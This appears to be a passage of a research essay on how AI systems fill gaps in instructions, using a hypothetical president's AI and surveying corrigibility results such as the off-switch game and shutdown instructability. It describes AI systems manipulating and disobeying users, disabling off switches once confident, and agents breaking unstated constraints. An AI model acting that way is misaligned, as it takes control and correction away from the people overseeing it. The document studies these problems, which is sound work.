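| She cuts roads whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | Cuts roads | Either |
| She does what she values most | 1 | 0 | Cuts roads | Cutting roads |
| She does what she values least | −1 | 0 | Cuts roads | Cutting operations |

All three explanations predict her decision perfectly, and would even if she made it a hundred times, but they imply different things about what a helpful system should do next.

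A wrong guess can leave the person much worse off. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this loss as regret, the difference between the best result she could have had and the one she gets. With values between −1 and 1 and a single choice, regret can be as high as 2. A system that cuts roads risks a regret of 2, because she might value cutting roads at −1 and cutting operations at 1. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is never more than 1, and a system that knows nothing about her reward function cannot guarantee a lower figure. This agrees with a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work: for any policy the system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible regret.

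Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. All three explanations in the table are close to this minimum, because a programmer could build each one from a full description of her behaviour and a few short instructions.

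A realistic explanation would probably take a much longer program, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects her and in what circumstances. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many such details.

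We also cannot use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite. Suppose we take a realistic explanation of her behaviour, reverse all the values in the reward function, and have the planner reverse them again before using them. Her predicted behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could always design one in which the true explanation is short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, rather than prove, that realistic explanations are more complex, and they give informal arguments for this. They found that some repairs, such as counting a program's running time as well as its length, did not solve the problem.

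Opposite explanations of the same behaviour are sometimes both plausible. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. In that case she is relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has the one hand that beats hers. The reward functions in the two explanations are exact opposites in this situation.

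### Whose assumptions?

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that nobody could learn these "normative assumptions" from observation alone.

Language models pick up many of these assumptions from text. People often write about why somebody did something, and a model trained on their writing is unlikely to suppose that a president always does what she values least. Caputo compares training data to legal precedent, which both guides judges and limits what they can decide. The theorem shows that a system needs such assumptions and that observing the president for longer could never replace them, but it does not show that a system with them would misread anyone. Trusting what people write about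 one another is also an assumption of this kind, and the developers have made it on the president's behalf.

The assumptions also won't be entirely correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour will ever be free of error.

It therefore matters whose assumptions the system uses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect how people assess their own values, so the president might interpret her record differently from one week to the next.

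In practice, the assumptions come largely from writers the president has never met and from the people who rate a model's answers during training. Razeghi points to research showing that the choice of raters affects what the training data represent. Suppose again that the president has cut the roads budget three years running. A model that had learned mainly from political journalism might assume that politicians cut whatever they care about least, and would then conclude that she cares little about roads. One that had learned mainly from ministers' memoirs might assume that they cut whatever the finance ministry tells them to, and could then infer almost nothing from the cuts about how much she cares about roads.

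The president can help by telling the system what she wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, her statement would be just another piece of behaviour to explain. But given ordinary assumptions about people, an instruction such as "protect the roads budget" is hard to misread.

Shared assumptions are therefore a good reply to premise 2 only where the president already has a preference, and she hasn't formed one about the roads or the operations. Armstrong and Mindermann's model includes a true reward function for the system to find, but there may be none where she hasn't formed a preference.

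### From interpreter to lawgiver

Hobbes and Bishop Hoadly both support premise 3, that whoever settles an open case decides it. Hobbes wrote in *Of Civil Laws* that all laws need interpretation, and that nobody can understand a written law well without knowing its purposes. He thought the legislator could untie any knot in the law, either by finding out its ends or by making "what ends he will", as Alexander did when he cut the Gordian knot. Only the legislator, he says, can use the second method. The president's AI uses both. It rejects the recount because it has found out her ends, but it makes a new end when it picks the roads plan, because until then nobody had aimed to shorten waits at the expense of the roads.

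Suber allows a milder description, in which filling a gap in a law differs from amending it. The AI has not contradicted anything the president said. But Suber adds that filling a gap still changes the law from vague to specific, and here the AI made the order specific.

Hoadly's remark about interpreters comes from *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ*, a sermon he preached before King George I in 1717. He argued that no churchman could have absolute authority to interpret Christ's laws. Christ does not step in to correct his interpreters, so anyone with such authority would be ruling in his place. Hoadly says this would be true whether or not the interpreters agreed with Christ.

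However, Hoadly made an exception for ordinary government. He says legislators sometimes have to leave interpretation to others, but they can take it back. They see what is happening and can and will step in when necessary, so they are still the real legislators. Law, in *Defence of Church Principles*, similarly replied to Hoadly that parents, masters and princes all have authority that is not absolute.

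By Hoadly's standard, the president is still the lawgiver if she can see what her AI is doing, can stop it, and will do so when necessary. A formal right to overrule it is not enough. Hobbes similarly says that silence can sometimes show consent, and that a judge's wrong decision can make new law if the sovereign should "know and allow it". So if the president reads that the roads are losing their money and lets the plan go ahead, the decision is hers as well as the system's, but if she never hears about it, her silence doesn't make it hers. Premise 3 should therefore say that whoever settles an open case decides it alone, unless someone with the power to reverse the decision knows about it and lets it stand. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority, though they would also ask whether the president knew enough to judge the plan.

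Hart had a different objection to Hoadly. An official scorer's ruling in a game is final, but he still has a scoring rule to apply, and he can apply it wrongly. If he could award points as he pleased, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". By the same reasoning, an AI that recounted the waiting list would be wrong even if nobody could overrule it, because the president's order settled that case. The scorer has a choice only in doubtful cases. Hart adds that courts have more power in such cases than scorers do, because their decisions become precedents. An AI that remembers its conclusions about the president and applies them to later orders is more like a court.

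### Independent but responsive

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) offers a way to accept that interpreters make choices while denying that they take those choices away from the principal. Political theorists had long disagreed about whether representatives should follow their voters' instructions or use their own judgment. Pitkin thought each side was partly right, because someone who only passes on voters' instructions, or who ignores what voters want, is not representing them. In her view, representatives should act independently in the interest of voters who are capable of judging for themselves. They should rarely go against voters' wishes, and should explain themselves when they do. They must also always be ready to respond to voters, even though they need not be responding all the time.

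By Pitkin's standard, the AI could choose the roads plan without taking charge of the president, as long as it was ready to give her its reasons and change the plan if she objected. This reply accepts premises 1 and 2, and rejects premise 3 only if "decides" means "decides instead of the principal".

The modest conclusion still holds, since Pitkin's representatives do decide part of what happens. Responsiveness is also less useful when the principal doesn't know what has been decided. Voters can see that a road is falling apart and complain about it, but the president's AI might settle thousands of cases that she never hears about, and its readiness to listen would make no difference to those. Some choices, such as cancelling an operation, may also be impossible to reverse by the time she objects.

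### Command by intent

Armies deliberately give orders that don't cover every case. In the nineteenth century, the Prussian army developed a style of command in response to Napoleon's way of waging war. Officers told their subordinates what to achieve and left them to work out how. The US Army added "commander's intent" to its main operations manual in 1982. The commander describes the purpose of an operation and the situation it should produce, so that subordinates can carry on when the original plan no longer works.

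This latitude serves the commander. Suppose a colonel orders a captain to cross a river by a particular bridge, but the bridge has collapsed. The captain will do better if he knows why the colonel wanted him across. The colonel has chosen to let the captain decide where to cross, and is more likely to get what he wants as a result. On this reply, as on Pitkin's, instructions leave cases open, but settling them doesn't take control away from the person in charge.

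Subordinates can treat a statement of intent as a clue to the one solution the commander has in mind, or as a set of limits within which they can look for the best solution themselves. This is like the difference between Dworkin's two orders to the sergeant, because only subordinates looking for the commander's own solution can fail by picking a different one.

An experiment with four US Army battalions, published in 2000, measured how often subordinates' decisions differ from what their commander intended. Each battalion commander issued orders that included a statement of intent, and his four company commanders made their own plans from these. The researchers then asked the company commanders what they would do in two unexpected situations, one in which a company could not complete its task and one in which it finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders judged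 whether the answers matched their intent.

The battalion commanders counted 17 matches out of 32. In three of these, the company commander had reached the right answer by misreading the information. In three more, he had chosen something substantially different, but his superior accepted it because he was thinking along the right lines. That left 11 real matches, or 34%. Company commanders who had worked for their superior longer did not seem to do any better. Only 16 company commanders took part, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

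Many of the mismatches came from misunderstandings or poor tactical knowledge, and a system that understood its principal well would make fewer of them. The three different decisions that the battalion commanders accepted support the reply better, because the commanders were content with choices they would not have made themselves.

The objection is right only that a commander knows roughly what he is leaving to his subordinates. The president did not know that her order let her AI use the roads budget, so she never decided to leave that choice to it. She would be much more like the colonel if she had listed the budgets the AI could draw on and told it to choose among them.

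Latitude also causes problems when several subordinates have it at once. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders a great deal of independence, and once a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. A president with a separate AI in each ministry could have similar trouble. Each AI might reasonably decide to take a little money from the road budget, and together they could leave nothing for repairs.

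### When the principal doesn't mind

The last reply is to accept all three premises but deny that the conclusion matters. If the principal is indifferent between two options, she loses nothing when someone else picks one. The president has no reason to care which of two equally good firms supplies a hospital's bandages. If she had to make every such choice herself, she would have less time for the choices she does care about. Many of the cases her orders leave open are probably like this.

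The roads and the operations are different, because she has never made up her mind about them. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a test in 1986 that can help distinguish this from indifference. If someone is indifferent between two options, even a small improvement to one of them should make her prefer it. A president who doesn't mind which firm supplies the bandages will take the one that offers a discount. But if the roads plan came with an extra mile of resurfaced road and she still couldn't say which plan she preferred, that would show she hadn't been indifferent. An AI could easily ask her this, but it would first have to suspect that the choice might matter to her.

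She can also be indifferent to each choice in a series but still care about the overall result. She may not care which firm supplies any one hospital, but object if the same firm ends up supplying them all. An AI that breaks every tie the same way could produce that result without going against her wishes in any single choice. If a vendor's training gives a model leanings that customers find hard to shift, as Park's experiments suggest, the vendor may have the most influence over the choices about which the president has no preference.

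## Following instructions and correctly predicting them: formal results

Suppose the president's AI is cancelling operations and she would want it to stop. It might stop because she orders it to, or because it predicts that she would want it to. As long as its predictions are right, the result for patients is the same. Mathematical models of both kinds of system help show when the difference matters to the person in charge, though most of them cover only the order to shut down.

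### Instructable and aligned systems

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes the interaction in five steps. The system does something that may influence the person (*D*₁). She asks it to carry on or to shut down (*H*). It decides how to respond (*D*₂), it does or doesn't shut down (*S*), and she ends up better or worse off (*U*). *H* = 0 is a request to shut down, and *S* = 0 means that the system has shut down, along with any other programs it has set to work. The decision and the shutdown are separate steps because a system might try to obey and fail, for instance if it has passed its work to programs that don't respond to her requests.

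A system is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. (𝔼 stands for an average over everything that might happen, and *U*ₛ₌₀ is how well off she would be if the system shut down.)

- **Obedience.** It shuts down whenever she asks: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that this must hold even for requests she would never normally make.
- **Vigilance.** She asks for shutdown whenever she needs it. If 𝔼[*U* | what she knows] < 𝔼[*U*ₛ₌₀ | what she knows], then *H* = 0.
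- **Caution.** On average, shutting it down would do her no harm: 𝔼[*U*ₛ₌₀] ≥ 0, where 0 is a neutral result.

Vigilance describes the person's behavior, but the system has to ensure it, for example by not deceiving her. She can ask for shutdown more often than necessary and still be vigilant, and someone who always asks for it is perfectly vigilant.

A "shutdown aligned" system shuts down whenever the human's values call for it, whatever she has ordered. If 𝔼[*U* | what she knows] < 𝔼[*U*ₛ₌₀ | what she knows], then *S* = 0. This is the same inequality as for vigilance, but here it implies shutdown directly instead of through her request.

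### The chatbot that inverts its orders

Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a highly capable future chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Only some users value the conversation. The chatbot can steer the conversation to influence whether a user asks to stop. It can also ignore a request to stop, perhaps by opening a new chat window.

A simple numerical example reproduces their results. Suppose continuing is worth 1 to a user who likes the chatbot and −1 to one who doesn't, stopping is worth 0, and the two kinds of user are equally common. A respectful, obedient chatbot doesn't influence what the user asks for, and it does what she asks. Users who like the chatbot ask it to continue and get 1, while the others ask it to stop and get 0, so the average is 1/2.

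Another chatbot manipulates each user into asking for the opposite of what she would otherwise have asked for, and then does the opposite of what she asks. The two reversals cancel out, so the chatbot stops exactly when the user would be better off without it. It therefore counts as shutdown aligned, even though it manipulates and disobeys every user.

Suppose the user's values change so that she only wants the chatbot to obey her. Obedience is worth 1 to her and disobedience is worth −1. The inverting chatbot disobeys every time, so it scores −1. A chatbot that always shut down would obey her by accident half the time, for an average of 0.

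| Chatbot | Original values | She only wants to be obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Respects and obeys | 1/2 | 1 |
| Manipulates and inverts | 1/2 | −1 |
| Always shuts down | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the user makes the same requests after the change as before, so even a better predictive system couldn't detect the change from her behaviour and begin to obey. The obedient chatbot follows her requests without needing to detect the change.

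### What each property guarantees

Both kinds of system benefit the person on average, provided that the systems are cautious. To prove this, Carey and Everitt consider the situations in which, as far as she can tell, shutdown would be better. A vigilant person asks for shutdown in all of them and an obedient system complies, so she gets what shutdown would give her. In every other situation, carrying on is at least as good as shutdown. Overall, 𝔼[*U*] ≥ 𝔼[*U*ₛ₌₀], and caution means that the right-hand side is at least 0. The proof for an aligned system is almost the same, except that the system shuts down without needing her request.

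Every shutdown instructable system is also shutdown aligned. The inverting chatbot shows that the reverse is false.

The difference appears when the person changes her mind. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner suggested that people want corrigible systems because they want non-obstruction, and another researcher, Michael Dennis, suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to get it. Carey and Everitt proved a version of this. Their test replaces the person's values with different ones, changes her requests to match, and checks whether the system still serves her at least as well as shutting down would. A system passes for every change that preserves her vigilance if, and only if, it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Shutdown alignment is not enough to pass, as the chatbot's score of −1 shows.

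To show that obedience is necessary, they imagine a change that makes disobedience extremely bad for her. If the system might disobey even one request, including one that would never normally arise, some such change would leave her worse off than shutdown. The president's AI might be right about her in every situation so far and still fail this test.

The theorem has two gaps that matter for her. It doesn't cover changes of mind that also make her less attentive, such as a growing interest in foreign policy that leaves her no time for hospitals. Non-obstruction also doesn't require caution, so a system that the hospitals can't run without can be non-obstructive even though it isn't shutdown instructable.

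### When an aligned system comes to obey

Carey and Everitt list four conditions that together make following the person's requests the only way for a system to be shutdown aligned. The system doesn't always shut down, its own decision determines whether it shuts down, and it is cautious. It must also be uncertain, meaning that whenever the person has asked for shutdown, or has failed to be vigilant, it can't rule out that her values call for shutdown.

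An aligned system must never miss a shutdown that the human's values call for. If any request might be a sign that such a shutdown is needed, the system has to comply with every request. It also can't let her vigilance lapse, because it would then lose the signal it relies on. The result is only "weak" instructability, because the system obeys the requests that a vigilant person actually makes but might ignore a request that she had no reason to make and never would.

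A system that knows its principal very well is unlikely to meet the uncertainty condition. Once the president's AI is sure that a particular order is a mistake, alignment no longer requires it to obey.

### The off-switch game

The idea that uncertainty makes a system obedient comes from work on "assistance games", in which a person and a machine share the goal of doing what is best for the person, but only she knows what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the simplest one, in which a robot has a plan worth *U* to the person. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her about the plan and wait for her to either approve it or switch the robot off.

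If the human always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. She approves the plan when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, which serves the robot's objective in both cases. If the robot's beliefs allow for both cases, waiting is strictly better than its other options. The robot in this game therefore has its own reason to include a checking step.

For example, suppose the AI believes the roads plan would be worth 2 to the president, but also believes there is some chance it has misjudged her and the plan would be worth −3. The last column assumes she rejects one good plan in twenty and approves one bad plan in twenty.

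| Chance the plan is bad for her | Act at once | Wait for a president who never errs | Wait for a president who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.49 |
| 1% | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.90 |

When the AI is fairly unsure whether its plan is good, it prefers to ask the president, even if she is fallible. When it puts the chance of a bad plan below about 3.4%, it prefers to act without asking her. If it is completely certain the plan is good, it has a reason to bypass anyone who ever makes mistakes.

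Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over its next best option is

Δ = σ²𝔼[π′(*U*)] − |μ|P(*C*)

where π(*U*) is the probability that she approves a plan worth *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The slope π′ measures how strongly her approval depends on whether the plan is any good. The robot waits if Δ is positive, so it becomes more willing to wait as its uncertainty and her judgment increase. In their example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler has very poor judgment, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

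Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### The cost of obeying someone who makes mistakes

People usually give more than one order, and a system can learn from each. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that always follows orders with one that treats each order as evidence about what the person wants and then does whatever seems best for her. They mention Teitelman's DWIM as an early example of the second approach.

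They prove that the best possible robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, provided its model of the person is correct. It always follows orders only if the person never gives a bad one. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from the robot's disobedience, but the robot also takes longer to learn from her orders because they are less reliable evidence.

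In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order called for the best available action, which it would have taken anyway. A president served by such a robot would get better results than if it obeyed her, but her orders would no longer change what it did.

All this assumes that the robot has the right model of what the person cares about. Milli and colleagues also tested robots whose models left out some of what mattered to the person. These robots disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had just followed orders. For instance, if the president's AI had a model of her that left out road safety, it could take her order to restore the roads budget for a mistake. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but still learned what the person wanted.

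As a remedy, they propose a trial period in which the robot follows its first ten orders unconditionally and checks how often it would have chosen the same action after seeing only that order. With the method of inference they recommend, its choice should match the order almost every time. If the two often differ, the robot's model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

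### Fully updated deference

The robot in the off-switch game waits because the person's answer gives it information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that her answer is its only source of this information. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

AI safety researchers call the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. The president's AI could learn about her from her speeches, budgets and reactions to earlier plans. Once it has learned everything it can from these and can predict what she would say, asking her tells it nothing new. Since she may also answer slowly or wrongly, the AI then has some reason not to ask.

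This can happen even when the AI is unsure what she wants, because an agent that can't learn more about its goals behaves exactly as if it were sure of them. If asking her would not reduce its uncertainty, the AI can weigh the possibilities by their likelihood and choose the plan with the best average result.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two obstacles that come earlier in the argument. An AI might not value learning, in which case the argument for waiting does not apply. Even if it does value learning, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

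### When each side knows something different

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows, which is not true of the president and her AI. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant doesn't. The assistant has a piece of code and knows whether it was written for the old version or the new one, which she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

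| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Both do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So even though the user never makes a mistake and the assistant has the same goal as her, both do best when the assistant sometimes acts without permission.

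Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to the user without loss if she knows everything relevant that it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows. When neither condition holds, giving her more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it asks about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3. Asking is partly a signal, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer something from being asked.

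Communication has a similar effect. If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her. In the file example, this would raise the average to 2, because she would run the code only when it suited her system. If instead she can tell the assistant everything she has observed, it can make every decision itself and do equally well. So if the president and her AI could brief each other fully, the results in the model would be equally good whichever of them decided.

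### When the system is wrong about her

Prediction is most dangerous when the system is wrong and can't discover its error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error and the system believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

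The faulty system values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever she recommends. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50. This is an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she can make up in the other cases, since no outcome is worth more than 2 to her.

Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help. The faulty system treats her order as evidence about θ. It is trying to serve her and is uncertain about what she wants, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends, but it is uncertain about the wrong thing, because by its own figures it should carry on whether θ is 0 or 1.

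Carey and Everitt describe a related failure in which the system misjudges its own influence. A person has three options and prefers one of them. The system can manipulate her into naming a different one, for a small gain, and then correct for the distortion. The average result is better than 2/3 if the system is right about how the manipulation affects her, but the result is −2/3 if it is wrong. A system that leaves her alone and does what she says gets 2/3 either way.

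Even without a programming error, a confident system can leave the person with no way to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give the example of a person and a robot building a shape out of blocks. The shape she wants needs a block at the side next. The shape the robot expects needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If she puts a block on top, she confirms the robot's mistake. If she puts one at the side, the robot reasons that someone building the other shape might have done the same half the time, so its belief in her shape rises only from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* starts at 1/4, it reaches 2/5. Whenever *b* is below 1/3, it stays below 1/2 and the robot finishes the wrong shape whichever block she places. (The example leaves out odd moves, such as putting a block far away from the others, which would typically make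 a robot lose confidence and stop.)

They fix this by having the robot treat her move as a deliberate message. Anyone who wanted the other shape could have made that clear by building upwards, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean that she wants the shape that needs it there. It then gets her goal right after one move, however wrong its initial prediction was. The method works only if each goal has a move that can signal it. The robot still predicts what she wants, but she can now overturn a wrong prediction, which she could not do with the earlier robot.

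Most of these games are tiny because assistance games are very hard to solve, but larger ones are becoming possible. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites AssistanceZero, a method that learned to help people build things in Minecraft, where each person could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals.

### Building obedience in

If uncertainty can't be relied on to make a system obey, designers could require obedience directly. In Carey's example, suppose fixed code makes the system shut down whenever the person orders it to. The person recommends the safe action and then orders a shutdown. A working system takes the safe action, for a result of 1. A faulty one ignores her recommendation but obeys the shutdown order, for a result of 0. This raises her average result from a negative number to 0.9.

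The code fails if the faulty system can reach its goal by a route where the shutdown order doesn't apply, because the system will take that route. Rewarding the system for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down is more promising, but trivial details then determine whether it gains or loses slightly by avoiding the switch, and so whether it avoids it. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong, along with some reason for the system to keep it.

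*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five goals for an AI system, with waiting for the person first and usefulness last. In a one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game, such a system always waits for her, whatever each side knows and however poor her judgment. It waits even when it is certain about what she wants. In the file example, always asking would lower the average payoff from 7/4 to 1 if the system couldn't tell the user which code it had, but would lose nothing if it could.

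Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. A corrigible system can leave the person worse off on average, for instance if she approves bad plans, and a system that ignores her can leave her better off. The ranked system is guaranteed to benefit her only if she is vigilant and shutting it down is harmless, which Carey and Everitt also assume.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the problem is as hard as all this suggests. Under a well-known theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, a system that prefers what would happen if nobody pressed its shutdown button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. The theorem assumes that the system's preferences depend only on the results, not on whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up on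 a walk, but drops it when asked. A system could similarly prefer to finish its task unless someone asks it to stop. Thorstad also argues that the technical solutions so far carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make systems perform worse, and that designers need better evidence of the danger before accepting that loss.

That argument is mainly about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and preventing one might take much less obedience than keeping a president in charge of her health service. The argument does support building obedience into the system's objectives, as Nayebi does, instead of hoping that obedience will follow from uncertainty.

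### What the models leave out

Carey and Everitt propose making a system instructable by letting it pursue any goal, but only in ways that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. But vigilance and caution both depend on *U*, the person's true values. A designer who could write those down could build a system to maximise them and would have much less need for instructions. Corrigibility was also supposed to protect people when designers got the values wrong. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest substitutes, such as training AI advisers to debate a plan's merits in front of the person, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. These might approximate the conditions, but the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1.

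Vigilance is also a weak condition. It depends on what the person knows, so a president who knows almost nothing about her AI's plans still counts as vigilant if the AI serves her well enough on average. Carey and Everitt's conditions could therefore all hold even if she never hears about the roads plan, in which case the AI would have made the decision by Aghion and Tirole's test.

Even the meaning of "shutdown" is unclear for a system that people depend on. Cutting the power to an AI that runs an electricity network or schedules operations could be dangerous. Ideally the system would hand its work back to people in an orderly way, but somebody would have to define what that involves.

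Carey and Everitt think solving the shutdown problem is probably key to handling other instructions, because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. But the president wants shorter waits, and a system that has shut down gives her neither the roads plan nor the operations plan. To choose between them, she needs to be able to give instructions other than "stop".

The assistance games, like Armstrong and Mindermann's model, also assume that the person already has a preference for the AI to learn. The president has no preference between worse roads and cancelled operations, so the AI in the off-switch game has no reason to consult her. In these models, only the chatbot user who simply wants to be obeyed gains anything from making a decision herself, so they mostly leave out another possible reason to ask the president, which is that the decision belongs to her.

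## How current models settle unclear requests, and how well people check them

The robot in the off-switch game calculates whether asking is worthwhile. Language models have no such calculation built in, so whether one would ask the president about the roads or choose a plan and start work depends on habits it acquired in training. Researchers have begun to measure those habits and to study whether the people in charge notice what a model has decided.

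### Judgments that the principles leave open

Developers train models partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Buyl and colleagues found that these raters have wide latitude, and measured how raters and models use it. They used a list of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair, if either, each principle favoured. Sometimes the principles that apply all favour the same answer. Sometimes they conflict, as when "take an aspirin" is the more helpful reply but "see a doctor" does more to refer the person to an expert. In other cases, no principle favours either answer.

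The verdicts came from two public datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted in roughly 15–20% of response pairs. Buyl and colleagues call a verdict arbitrary if the principles agree and the verdict goes against them. To compare priorities, they treated each conflict as a match between two principles, let the rater's verdict decide the winner, and ranked the principles much as chess federations rank players. The gap between two raters is the share of the 210 pairs of principles that they rank in opposite orders. It would be 0% for identical rankings and about 50% for two random ones.

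| Who judged | Arbitrary verdicts, HH-RLHF | Arbitrary verdicts, PKU | Gap from human priorities, HH-RLHF | Gap from human priorities, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
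| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

On HH-RLHF, the human verdicts went against the agreed principles more than a quarter of the time. Some of those verdicts may reflect reasonable disagreement with GPT-4o, since its reading of each principle set the standard. GPT-4o's own low rate of such verdicts means very little for the same reason.

The gaps in priorities matter more for control. A reward model is a program that learns to predict raters' verdicts and then grades a language model during training. The Llama reward model reproduced the human priorities fairly well, but the Llama language model trained with it did not. The language model's gap on HH-RLHF barely changed, from 69.0% before this training to 71.2% after.

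Newer models have replaced every model in the table, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The problem with lists of principles is more lasting. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer cases without guidance but probably creates more conflicts among them.

More recent models also differ from one another. In one of Park's business dilemmas, tests at a food plant show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep monitoring it or halt production. In all 20 dilemmas, when the wording was neutral, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the option closer to their vendors' stated values. When Park added a reason to choose the other option, such as imminent bankruptcy, GPT's usual recommendation changed in 15 of 60 cases and Claude's in one. A president who pleaded urgency could therefore get different advice from different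 vendors' models.

Training can also change whose interests a model puts first. Park asked Meta's Llama to rank five groups in decisions such as cost cuts. Before alignment training, Llama put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After training, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Choosing between drivers and patients requires the same kind of ranking. Neither study gave several models the same written rules to interpret, so it remains unclear how much models differ because their makers gave them different rules, and how much because they interpret similar rules differently.

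### Asking and guessing

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle ambiguous or incomplete instructions. They gave 48 computer tasks to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and ran each model in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its input), for a total of 20,160 runs. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Agents that asked questions received no answer.

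When the goal was unclear, task completion was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. In one task, the researchers deleted a ban on access to restricted material and checked whether the agent followed it anyway. They supplied tools that made such violations easy, so violations would probably be less common in ordinary work.

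The president's order resembles the tasks with missing constraints, because its goal is clear but it doesn't specify which budgets are off limits. If she had meant to protect the roads and forgotten to mention it, her AI would probably have cut waiting times on schedule, and she couldn't have told from the waiting times that anything was wrong.

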